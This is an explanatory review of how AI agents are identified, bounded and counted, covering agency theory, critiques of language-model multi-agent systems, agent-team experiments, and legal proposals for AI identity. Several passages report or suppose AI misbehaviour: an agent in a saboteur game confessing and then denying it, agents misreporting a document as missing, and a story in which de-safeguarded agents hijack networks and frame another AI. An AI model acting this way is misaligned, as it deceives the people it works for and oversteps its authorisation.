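3. Identify the decisions. A variable is a decision if its rule adapts for the sake of something it affects. The mouse's choice qualifies, because the mouse would stop adapting if its choice no longer affected anything.
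4. Identify the goals by cutting off each variable's effects. If position no longer affected the chance of cheese, the mouse would ignore changes in the ice, so position was only a means. Cheese still matters when it leads to nothing further.
5. Group connected decisions and goals into one agent.

The procedure provably finds the right agents under certain assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally and can learn about each change. Because it relies on experiments, it can distinguish a goal from a lucky side effect, which is often impossible from observation alone.

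The procedure gives two answers for the thermostat. If the heater is replaced with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, most programs trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) follow a fixed rule after training, so the agent is the training process as a whole. A language-model agent may do better on this test than the thermostat, because it can change its behaviour when told that a tool now works differently.

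### One workshop as five agents and as one

Suppose a workshop has five machines, each with a program that decides every morning whether to make ten doors or ten bonnets. Each program earns 3 points per door and 2 per bonnet, so all five make doors and earn 30 points each.

An engineer records each program's choice and its points. She cuts the reward for doors on the third machine to 1 point and tells its program. Doors would now earn it 10 points and bonnets 20, so it switches to bonnets, while the other four programs don't change their choices. She repeats the test on each of the other machines and gets the same result. By Kenton and colleagues' procedure, she has found five agents, because there are five decisions, each connected to a separate goal.

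An accountant at head office records only the workshop's production plan and its total points. The plan is to make 50 doors, which earns 150 points. When he cuts the reward for doors to 1 point everywhere, the plan changes to 50 bonnets, which earns 100 points. If the workshop got 150 points whatever it made, the plan would no longer change with the rewards. He has found one decision and one goal, so the workshop is a single agent.

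Neither is mistaken, since the engineer needs her description to repair a machine and the accountant's is enough to set prices. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. They give some advice on this choice, for example that it must be clear how to measure and change each variable, but their procedure does not determine which variables to use.

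However, the accountant's description works only because the programs don't interfere with each other. In the earlier example, Ana's agent insists on Monday and Ben's on Tuesday, so no meeting takes place. An observer who treats the pair as one agent that wants a meeting will predict wrongly. Saying that the pair wants to avoid a meeting also fails, because a meeting will take place if Ana comes to prefer Tuesday. An observer can choose what to record, but that choice doesn't determine whether the resulting description predicts correctly when tested.

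Where a modeller draws an agent's boundary matters for safety analysis. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents in a detailed model of this system and one in a less detailed model, and they consider both descriptions accurate. But it is wrong to describe the critic as an agent and the actor as a mere mechanism, because that implies the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward, when it is.

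The procedure can also merge agents that most people would consider separate. When a robot and the human it assists have the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it. The procedure therefore has difficulty with teams whose members fully share a goal, which are a standard case in the canonical view.

### Agency relative to a frame

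In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, as speed is in physics. They begin with four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that the observer must make a separate commitment to decide whether each condition holds.

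The argument about the boundary uses an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program might include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two. The argument about the source of action relies on Kenton and colleagues' result that whether a system contains an agent can depend on the variables chosen to describe it.

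An observer can too easily attribute goals to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. A goal of indifference, which assigns every outcome a value of zero, is consistent with any behaviour, since nothing the system does could be a mistake. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule out the silly ones. Adaptation raises a similar problem, because a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

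The argument about goals is stronger than the one about adaptation. The adaptation argument mainly shows that people use the word in two senses, and they can settle the matter by saying which they mean. But two observers who agree on what "goal" means and on everything the system has done can still attribute different goals to it.

Abel and colleagues call the observer's commitments "arbitrary", which goes further than their argument. They suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains. The comparison with physics also counts against the idea that any answer is acceptable, because the choice of frame determines the answer. A passenger may walk at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and physics has an exact rule for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical so far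 and that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof.

### Boundaries without an observer

Some researchers look for agency in the system itself. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines autonomy in biology as a system's ability to regenerate the constraints that make it what it is, while matter flows in and out. A cell, for example, keeps rebuilding its own membrane, so its boundary seems to exist whether or not a biologist is looking. This answer is plausible for organisms, but it doesn't help Jennings much, because Ana's calendar agent relies on the firm's engineers and the operating system to maintain its boundary.

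*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a test that could also apply to software. To have agency, a system must irreversibly transform the information it receives and be able to change that transformation over time. The test concerns the system's internal dynamics, not an observer's interests, but whoever applies it must first decide which dynamics are internal.

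A statistical definition might do this. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that once those states are known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. For Ana's agent, the blanket would consist of everything it receives and sends. Hallgren (2025), in *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, points out that such blankets exist at every scale, including those of a cell, an organ and the whole body. The definition can therefore be used to find boundaries, but not to determine which of them belong to agents.

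Hallgren considers a possible solution from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, which is to choose the scale at which the system's present state best determines its next one. Random noise makes the next state less predictable if the scale is too fine, and important detail is lost if it is too coarse. But this method requires a full account of how the system changes at each scale, which is rarely available, and somebody has to propose the scales to compare.

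### Agents made of agents

If boundaries exist at several scales, one agent may contain others. A company can pursue a goal through its departments, which pursue goals through their staff. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that researchers lack a good mathematical theory of such nested agents and that this is a serious gap for AI safety. He uses Dennett's intentional stance as a working test, calling a collection a "superagent" if it is useful to treat it as an agent, but he doesn't consider this a satisfactory answer.

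Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The objects must represent something like goals and beliefs. The theory must also be able to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company that gains power over its employees. He thinks Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant, come close but suit actions better than beliefs or goals.

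In a stochastic game, which researchers use to model multi-agent systems, one can combine Ana's and Ben's agents into one by pairing their actions and their observations. If their rewards differ, however, the game does not specify a reward for the pair. One could add the two rewards, but the pair may not behave as if it were maximising the sum.

A reader's review of Kulveit's piece offers a model of when a group has a purpose of its own. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. If one player wants to match the other and believes he will anticipate and avoid any definite choice, flipping gives her the best chance. But two flips are never the single best choice for the pair, whatever goal they share. Two flips produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so their value is the average of the four, and the pair could do at least as well by choosing the best result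 directly. Both players can therefore act with a purpose when the pair has none. The model is very simple, but it shows that a collection can fail a precise test of whether it is an agent.

### One agent as many

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the idea of nesting in the other direction, to what looks like a single mind, and argue that intelligence is plural and social. Their main evidence is a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate in these steps, with different perspectives that question and correct one another. Experiments that strengthened this debate showed that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. Rewarding the models only for correct answers was enough to increase this behavior,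 which nobody had trained them to produce.

This is good evidence that debate helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that the model contains several agents. The voices are all in one text, so each has access to everything the others have written, and none has a private state or an interface. Jennings would not count them as separate agents.

Evans and his co-authors also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and then combine the results. These copies can have separate contexts, so the comparison with a society is closer. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents whose abilities exceed those of any one model. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their description of an agent that "appears singular, but is a multitude". On their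 account, models, memories and tools form a temporary assembly whose make-up changes with the context.

Current products partly fit this description. *Compound Agents Agenda* (Gorbachev, 2026) lists components an agent may have, including a model, a harness, a history of interactions and sometimes a router, which chooses a model for the next step. Ana's agent might use one model to read her email and another to plan her trip. Its identity can't depend on a particular model if it changes models several times an hour. In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) notes that "an AI" can mean the weights, one running instance or a persona that several models share. He argues that we can't tell from any of these who is bound when somebody makes a deal with an AI. He proposes that groups of instances that act together be treated like human organisations.

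### When a chosen boundary has effects

A boundary that someone chose can still have practical effects. People decided where to draw the border between two countries, but it determines which police force may make an arrest. In Ana's firm, an engineer gave Ana's agent access to her mailbox and denied it to Ben's agent. A visitor may describe the two programs as one scheduling system, but the mail server will still refuse requests from Ben's agent. If Ben's agent can affect Ana's only through messages, those messages are part of a Markov blanket, which an observer who knew nothing of the engineer's design could in principle discover by measurement.

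Liability can also depend on which boundary is chosen. In the interview *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List says that to be an agent, a group must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. Unlike a crowd moving through a public square, a suitably organised company can meet these conditions. The law can then hold the company liable even if no individual employee is to blame, and make it pay compensation from its own assets. List thinks companies offer a template for AI systems, though he notes that it is unclear how to punish an AI with no assets to lose.

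These boundaries can differ. Suppose Ana's agent books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong week. Its permissions determined what it could book, but the firm has to pay, and an engineer who wants to stop the agent must find the running program. Neely accepts that a human, an AI or a group of both may fill the same role, but insists that a named person be responsible for the whole system. That person's responsibility may cover a dozen agents and the software that connects them.

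For a system that someone has designed, then, the boundary's dependence on an observer only qualifies the canonical view. The designer chooses the boundary, and permissions and interfaces make it effective. Identifying an agent's goals is also less of a problem, because Jennings defined an agent's goal as its design objective, which one can learn from the designer without inferring it from behaviour. Relying on the designer works less well for language-model agents because, although the designer's instructions are on record, training may have given the model other tendencies, which people can discover only by the kind of inference that Abel and colleagues discuss.

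The canonical view does not fully account for nested agents. Jennings allowed people to treat a team as one unit, but he did not explain when a team has goals of its own. Temporary assemblies challenge the view more directly, because his definition requires agents to be clearly identifiable. If a program creates copies of itself and merges their results while it runs, its designer may never have decided how many agents there would be or where each would end. The scaffold still gives each copy a context and a set of permissions, so an engineer with good records can reconstruct which copies existed at a given time, even if none of them still exist.

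## The view that most language-model agent teams are not multi-agent systems

Some multi-agent researchers doubt that several copies of a language model working on one job form a multi-agent system. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the recent research uses the field's vocabulary but ignores its principles. Its co-authors include Wooldridge, whose 1997 definition of an agent Jennings adopted.

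Proponents of this view accept that a language-model agent is reactive and proactive, since it responds to changes in its prompt and can divide a task into steps and carry them out. Their objections concern how the agents interact, what environment they share, when they act, and what researchers say about the group's behaviour.

### Four charges

Developers mostly train a language model on its own to answer a user's requests. A prompt then gives it a role such as "reviewer", and an orchestrator or a fixed script passes it the output of another model. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that such agents lack social behaviour of their own, such as working out what others want, negotiating with them and enlisting their help. As evidence they cite poor results on theory-of-mind tests, which measure whether a model can infer what somebody else believes or intends, and a study by Mert Cemri and colleagues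 in which 37% of team failures came from misalignment or bad coordination between agents. They add that many teams are really ensembles, in which several models answer the same question and a program takes the majority answer.

Jennings's definition doesn't require social ability, so a model with poor social skills can still be an agent under it. Scripted interaction doesn't disqualify a system either. DaimlerChrysler's engineers scripted their agents' auction, including the rule for breaking ties. The criticism is much stronger against ensembles, because models that never affect one another don't interact in the canonical view's sense.

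The second charge is that researchers build the environment around language models. Multi-agent designers traditionally assumed little about the agents that would occupy an environment, so an old diary script and a robot could share one. La Malfa and colleagues reviewed about 110 benchmark and evaluation papers published between 2023 and April 2025. They sorted the environments by how much each agent can observe, how predictable outcomes are, whether later states depend on earlier ones, whether change is discrete or continuous, and how much agents can alter the environment. Most were partially observable, deterministic and discrete, and the vast majority consisted of text.

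Text causes practical problems. A long history can outgrow a model's context, and models tend to merge all the text they are given without separating their own information from another agent's. In Camel, a framework in which two models prompt each other, the models sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in endless exchanges.

La Malfa and colleagues also object that language models are unpredictable, so an environment that contains them can't be deterministic. The objection holds from the point of view of a single agent, for which all the other agents are part of the environment. But the mathematical model separates an agent's policy from the rule that governs the environment, so a booking system, for example, can respond predictably to an unpredictable agent.

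The third charge concerns timing. Most teams either take turns or work in parallel on separate pieces. In an asynchronous system, each agent runs at its own pace and has to cope with whatever arrives. For example, an agent that receives data at irregular intervals may get a new batch before it has finished the last one, and must then store the new batch or ask the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers that model or discuss asynchronous interactions, compared with more than 1,400 entries in a public list of papers on language-model agents. They also criticise the use of ordinary prose where older systems had formal communication protocols.

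Finally, they criticise researchers for claiming emergent behaviour without measuring it. Of more than 60 papers that mention it, only a few define a clear metric, and most describe whatever the researchers found notable. In one well-known simulation of a small society, an instruction to one agent led others into complex behaviour, but the researchers never formally defined emergence. La Malfa and colleagues question whether interaction produced such behaviour, since a powerful model trained on human writing might produce it without interaction.

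The counts cover research papers up to the spring of 2025, not the products companies were running. They are good evidence of what researchers chose to study, but weaker evidence of what language-model agents can do.

### The objection to the word "agent"

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, object even to calling a single program of this kind an agent. They reserve full agency for "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves and are arguably all living organisms at present. They call language-model software merely "agentic", meaning it gives an impression of autonomy. The software transforms large arrays of numbers, and its critics say it has no goals apart from the prompts it receives. Gardner and Baulin call this an "agentic facade" and think that words such as "belief" and "planning" draw attention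 away from the mathematics.

This is a useful warning against reading too much into the label, but it is an objection to Jennings's definition and doesn't show that language models fail to meet it. His agents get their objectives from a designer, so getting a goal from a prompt doesn't disqualify a language model. The agents on the DaimlerChrysler line didn't maintain themselves either. Under Dennett's intentional stance, a system made of numbers can still have goals.

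Bădică and colleagues consider "agentic AI" largely a new name for an old field, and they too worry that developers will re-solve problems the field has already solved. But their criticism that these systems lack autonomy comes from La Malfa and colleagues, so they endorse that argument without adding independent evidence for it.

### The same task with tools and with peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways for agents to work together. An agent can treat another as a tool, with a well-defined input and output, or as a long-lived peer that has its own goals, with no clear hierarchy between the two. Anthropic found that agents work efficiently when they treat each other as tools but still have trouble working as peers.

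Suppose a client is coming to Ana's firm on Thursday and needs a room, a lunch and a demonstration by Ben. In the tool-like design, Ana's agent is an orchestrator that starts three sub-agents. The first is told to find a room for twelve people, searches the booking system, returns "Room 4" and ends. The second prices the lunch, and the third finds a gap in Ben's diary. If Room 4 floods on Wednesday, the sub-agent that chose it can't look for another because it no longer exists.

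In the peer design, the facilities department, the finance department and Ben each have an agent that was running before anybody planned the visit. The facilities agent replies that Thursday is full and offers Friday. Ben's agent refuses Friday because Ben has a deadline, but suggests hiring a room outside the firm. The finance agent agrees to pay if the lunch costs less. No agent is in charge, and the agents might fail to agree.

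| Jennings's property | Sub-agents called as tools | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable, with a clear boundary | Yes, but only while each one runs | Yes, and the boundary lasts |
| Situated in an environment | Yes, if it has tools of its own; otherwise it has only the orchestrator's text | Yes |
| Design objective | Yes, but the orchestrator writes it for each call | Yes, from its own principal |
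| Autonomy | Partial: it chooses its steps, but not when it starts or what it receives | Yes, including the choice to refuse |
| Flexibility | Within its task; it can't act between calls | Reactive and proactive |

A sub-agent therefore comes close to being an agent for a few minutes. It differs more from the canonical view in its relationships and interactions. Its one fixed relationship is with the orchestrator, and they usually exchange only a request and a reply. Even this difference is a matter of degree, since Jennings allowed for managers, and a sub-agent that answers "nothing on Thursday, but Friday is free" has made a counter-offer. A developer who gives sub-agents lasting memory, separate instructions and a way to message one another gradually turns an orchestrator with sub-agents into a multi-agent system.

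### How agent teams perform

A team of agents can perform poorly and still be a multi-agent system. Its performance does show how much social ability the models have, and whether separate agents achieve anything that one could not.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied a setup very close to the peer design. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which every agent had its own container, documents, credentials and principal, and could reach the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents shared a goal, while others, such as a buyer and a seller, had opposing goals.

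The agents could look up their peers in a directory, but whether they contacted anyone depended mainly on how the task was worded. They often contacted no one unless the instructions named the peer that had a missing document. One agent in an antitrust case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although a peer it had never contacted had the file. Lead agents often submitted their work before replies arrived, and did so more often in larger teams. No agent in the collection went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim, though some repeated a peer's calculations. These systems had real boundaries and separate interests, but the agents showed little of the initiative that La Malfa and colleagues expect of a social agent.

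Anthropic's August 2026 experiments tested larger groups. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all were given the same prompt and shared a forum where they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Anthropic compared this swarm with agents that worked alone, each on an assigned section of code.

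With the model Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or about ten flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

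Much of the swarm's advantage thus came from its freedom to choose where to look, which agents could have without a forum. No group had this freedom without the forum, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Still, the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, and the swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without being assigned to them.

Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, since one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic's other experiment required more coordination. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. They had a forum and a shared code repository, where agents proposed changes and the team either merged them into the main version or left them out.

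Every swarm produced a bad game, with a baffling interface that didn't run at human speed. The models nevertheless coordinated in different ways:

- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that the team merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. At 80 agents, the two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unresolved, often because the changes conflicted.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because the agents stayed out of each other's files.
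- Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both worked on shared files and merged a high proportion of changes.

Anthropic measured this sharing by how much of the code in an agent's files other agents had written, giving more weight to the files the agent contributed to most. A high merge rate can mean good coordination when agents share a lot of code, or almost no coordination when they share little.

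Anthropic also varied how the agents were organised. Some prompts told the agents to form teams, some specified teams such as programmers and play testers, and others made one agent the chief executive. These instructions made little difference. This is only weak evidence against organisational design, because a role described in a prompt lacks the enforced permissions that researchers such as Ferber had in mind.

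*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of app development, found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of around eight agents and rose in larger teams.

Anthropic also tested whether groups of agents can pool what their members know. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among them. Groups of agents running Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty came from dividing the information among agents.

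Earlier comparisons held the amount of computation fixed. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions whose answers require several linked facts. With equal reasoning budgets, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use its context was badly degraded. Many of the gains credited to teams may therefore have come from extra computation.

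Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using models up to the GPT-5 generation. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 63% and a single agent scored 35%, because the team could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could see, and only the third agent did necessary work. Across all benchmarks, using a team had an average effect close to zero.

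Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in a later check, but the exact figure is uncertain. A team of peers still improved the result by 6% on a set of office tasks where the single agent scored 63%. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant when they accounted for having data from only six benchmarks.

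The taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues helps to explain such failures. Kim and colleagues summarise it as 14 failure modes covering specification errors, misalignment between agents, and verification failures. Bad instructions and missing checks can also ruin a single agent's work, so the misalignment failures are the most relevant to whether teams lack social ability. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that the taxonomy concerns cooperative agents and leaves out problems such as misrepresentation between organisations.

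### What has changed since the critique

The criticism about timing has weakened the most. The agents in Anthropic's swarms ran at the same time on separate machines, and the message hub that Shekkizhar and colleagues used let an agent keep working after it sent a message. Lead agents that submit their work too early are making a mistake typical of asynchronous systems. The research that La Malfa and colleagues asked for is more relevant now that such systems exist.

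Environments have also become less dependent on text. A code repository or a database keeps its state outside every model's context, and ordinary programs can use it too. But agents still describe most of their plans and findings to each other in prose.

The evidence on social behaviour is mixed. Sonnet 5's code sharing and the Mythos 5 groups' decisions show improvement, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained either model with other agents. Newer models were also better at noticing which of several sources was lying. But in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, recent models still relied on their instructions for whom to ask. Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but aren't inclined to act on this unprompted.

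Researchers can now measure some kinds of emergence. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents carry together but none carries alone. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin, seeing one coin doesn't reveal whether the two match, but seeing both does. That one bit of information is entirely synergistic. Riedl tested for something similar in how agents' past behaviour predicts the group's future.

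In one experiment, each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or what the others had guessed, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that groups of ten passed its statistical tests for emergence. Without further instructions, the agents showed synergy over time but little alignment with one another. Prompting them to think about the other agents made the group more stable.

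This answers the complaint that nobody can measure emergence, but only for a simple game and for synergy between pairs. Many accounts of agent groups are still observations. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where 27 agents from several model families each have their own computer and memory file. In a game with secret saboteurs, one agent accidentally confessed in the group chat and then denied it. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the group came to doubt its own records, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. This looks like a failure of the group, since one member had the right answer, but a single incident can't show how often such failures happen or whether the interaction caused them.

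### Several agents or one program

Wooldridge praised the structure of DeepMind's co-Scientist a year after co-writing the critique. The two positions are compatible because the critique is about many systems, not all of them. An orchestrator with specialised sub-agents also fits well with the field's early work on "cooperative distributed problem solving", which included Smith's Contract Net. It fits less well with the 1998 description of multi-agent systems, which excluded global control.

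Tool-like sub-agents can also be good engineering. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge the argument that simple orchestrators and workflows are enough, and that most practical problems don't need an open environment. A developer who only needs sub-agents to find a room, a price and a free time in a diary has little reason to make them able to refuse. An orchestrator can also check every result in one place. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work errors caused in each design, with a single agent scoring 1. Agents that worked separately scored 17.2 and orchestrated teams scored 4.4, though the designs differed much less in how many tasks they failed.

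Whether such a system contains several agents is partly a question about what would change if one agent did all the work. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a precise answer for teams that share a model. At each step, the team's program selects a role and sends the model that role's instructions together with the history so far. A single conversation can switch to the same instructions at the same point. The model then receives the same input and has the same probability of giving each answer, so by induction the whole transcript has the same probabilities too. This requires three conditions:

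1. A tool always gives the same result for the same input.
2. The choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
3. The model's answers involve no randomness, or both versions use the same random choices.

The argument also applies only if every role sees the shared history. In experiments, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini, a single conversation performed about as well as the teams, and it cost less because it could reuse computation on text it had already processed. A team that meets these conditions can reasonably be described as one program that calls a model many times.

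A team of agents can run on one computer and still be a multi-agent system, since one computer can simulate any number of agents with separate memories. Bussmann and Schild, for example, simulated a whole factory of agents. Whether the team is a multi-agent system depends on whether merging the agents' contexts would change what the system does. If Ana's and Ben's agents share a model, that model could read both diaries in one conversation and find a time to meet. But it would also have Ana's medical appointments in its context when it acted for Ben, and it would have to represent both people in any disagreement.

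An experimenter could therefore start with three interventions. The first is to merge the agents' contexts and see whether their behaviour changes. The second is to give one agent a different objective, as in Kenton and colleagues' procedure, and see whether it starts to refuse or bargain while the others keep to their own goals. The third is to delay one agent and see whether the others carry on or wait for its output. A system whose parts keep private information, pursue separate objectives and act at their own pace has several agents in Jennings's sense, even if they all run on the same weights.

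More evidence is needed to show that the agents achieve something together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a team doesn't demonstrate collective intelligence by outperforming a single call to a model. The team must be compared with a strong single agent that has the same computing budget, and with versions of itself that lack communication or divided roles. For Anthropic's flaw search, the version without communication would have 45 agents with the same freedom to search anywhere, but no forum.

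## Can AI agents be told apart and counted?

Two calendar programs that a firm installed easily meet Jennings's requirement that an agent be clearly identifiable. Language-model agents meet it less easily because they can copy themselves in seconds and often share a job with models from other companies.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats telling AI agents apart and counting them as a legal problem. When an AI causes harm, someone has to identify it before a court can decide who should be held responsible.

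### Seventeen copies and an offence

Their main example is a story set in 2030. A phone assistant built on a future version of Claude offers to speed up a household's internet connection. The owner agrees, and the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself. Some copies measure the network's performance, and others consult a service built on GPT-7. A group of cheap Qwen agents examines the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the home's devices, coordinates with them all.

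Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. One or more of the AIs have used default passwords to connect the home network to other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, which is a felony under American law. The logs show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the connections, but nobody claims it. The Qwen agents no longer exist. An outside mapping service they consulted maintains that its AIs only relayed users' data.

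Arbel and his co-authors don't identify the culprit but sketch one possibility, in which a criminal removes the safeguards from a single instance of GPT-7 and tells it to build a network of hijacked machines. The GPT-7 instance then starts fifteen Qwen agents, which lay a trap for an innocent Claude. The table counts the agents in this version, leaving out the mapping service and assuming that Alexa is one running program.

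| Counted by | What counts as one agent | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything that runs on the same weights | 3, or 4 if Alexa's custom version of Claude is a separate model |
| Running instance | Each running copy | 35: eighteen Claudes, fifteen Qwens, GPT-7 and Alexa |
| Configuration | All copies with the same instructions and tools | 7, if there are three kinds of Claude, two kinds of Qwen, GPT-7 and Alexa |
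| Goals | Everything that works towards the same end | 2: one group wants a faster connection and the other wants hijacked machines |

The last count is the least certain because it assumes that the Claudes don't mind which of them helps the household, and no one could tell from the logs whether that is true. If each Claude wants to be the one that helps, they are 18 agents with competing goals, and adding Alexa and the criminal's group brings the total to 20.

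Each way of counting agents is useful for some purpose, as with the workshop that its engineer counted as five agents and its accountant as one. A company that has found a flaw in Claude needs to know which programs use Claude's weights, while an engineer who wants to end the intrusion needs to know which instances are running.

Agents are also hard to follow over time. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) describes a user who copies her assistant, Spot, for her sister, along with some of its memories. The user later moves her own Spot to a newer model, while her sister keeps the old model but rewrites the instructions. There are now clearly two programs, but it is less clear which of them, if either, inherits the original Spot's reputation and promises. On the relational view, the answer depends on which one other people still deal with as Spot.

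### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might want to establish. Thin identity connects an AI's act to a human principal, much as banks must know which customer is behind a payment. Thick identity distinguishes the AI agents themselves. It requires sorting them into lasting units, each with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that committed the act.

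Thin identity is difficult to establish. A criminal can create new agent instances far more easily than false human identities, and even honest users have some reason to prefer that nobody can trace their agents' mistakes to them. But once an investigator has linked an agent to a person, courts already know how to deal with that person.

The argument that courts will also need thick identity starts with an employee who attacks somebody at work. The law punishes employees as well as employers because the employer often could not have foreseen or prevented the attack, while the employee could have chosen not to commit it. Similarly, a user can't check every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of delegating to it. The user may also be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Leibo and colleagues describe an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its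 owner's death. If that AI then causes harm, courts may have no human to trace it to through thin identity.

Punishing an AI makes sense only if the punishment changes what it does. Arbel and his co-authors point out that agents already adapt to disadvantages, for example by moving work to the cloud when local hardware is slow. They expect an agent to avoid a fine for the same reason if it would take away resources the agent needs, though they don't claim that AIs feel fear or pain. They also built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. This makes it plausible that punishment would change an AI's behavior, but an agent that has just read about a penalty in a simulation may give it more weight than one in the middle of a long job.

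The penalty must also reach the right agent, and copies of a model make this difficult in the same way identical twins would. Suppose two twins live in a town where the same twin always gets the blame. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, she can misbehave freely. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, the one who gets the blame will confess to everything and give her property to her sister before a court can seize it. The court has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, although they look the same in both.

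The legal scholar Jack Balkin holds instead that the law should ask only how to divide rights and duties among humans, in which case thin identity would be enough. This view is stronger than the comparison with employees suggests, because a person who can't supervise an agent can still decide whether to use it. If owners had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, whether or not they were careless, they would have a reason to buy safer agents and use risky ones less. The case for thick identity is strongest where there is no owner or where the damage is more than the owner can pay.

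### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and his co-authors propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which is owned by humans and run by AIs. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry records its owners and a public key, which others can use to verify its digital signature.

One or more AIs receive the matching private key, which gives them full control. They can issue tokens that grant narrower powers. In the wifi story, the original Claude might let one copy inspect the network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. A bank that receives a payment order would check the signature and the token's limits in a fraction of a second, without needing to know how many AIs are involved. An investigator could later follow the chain of tokens back to the corporation and its owners. By default the owners could lose only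 what they had invested, but a court could make them pay more if, for example, they had used the corporation to hide a fraud.

This arrangement deals with thin identity directly. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives, in the following way:

1. Agents need resources to achieve their goals, above all computing power, and the corporation holds these resources.
2. Courts can seize the resources, so an offence by any AI with a token can damage all the others.
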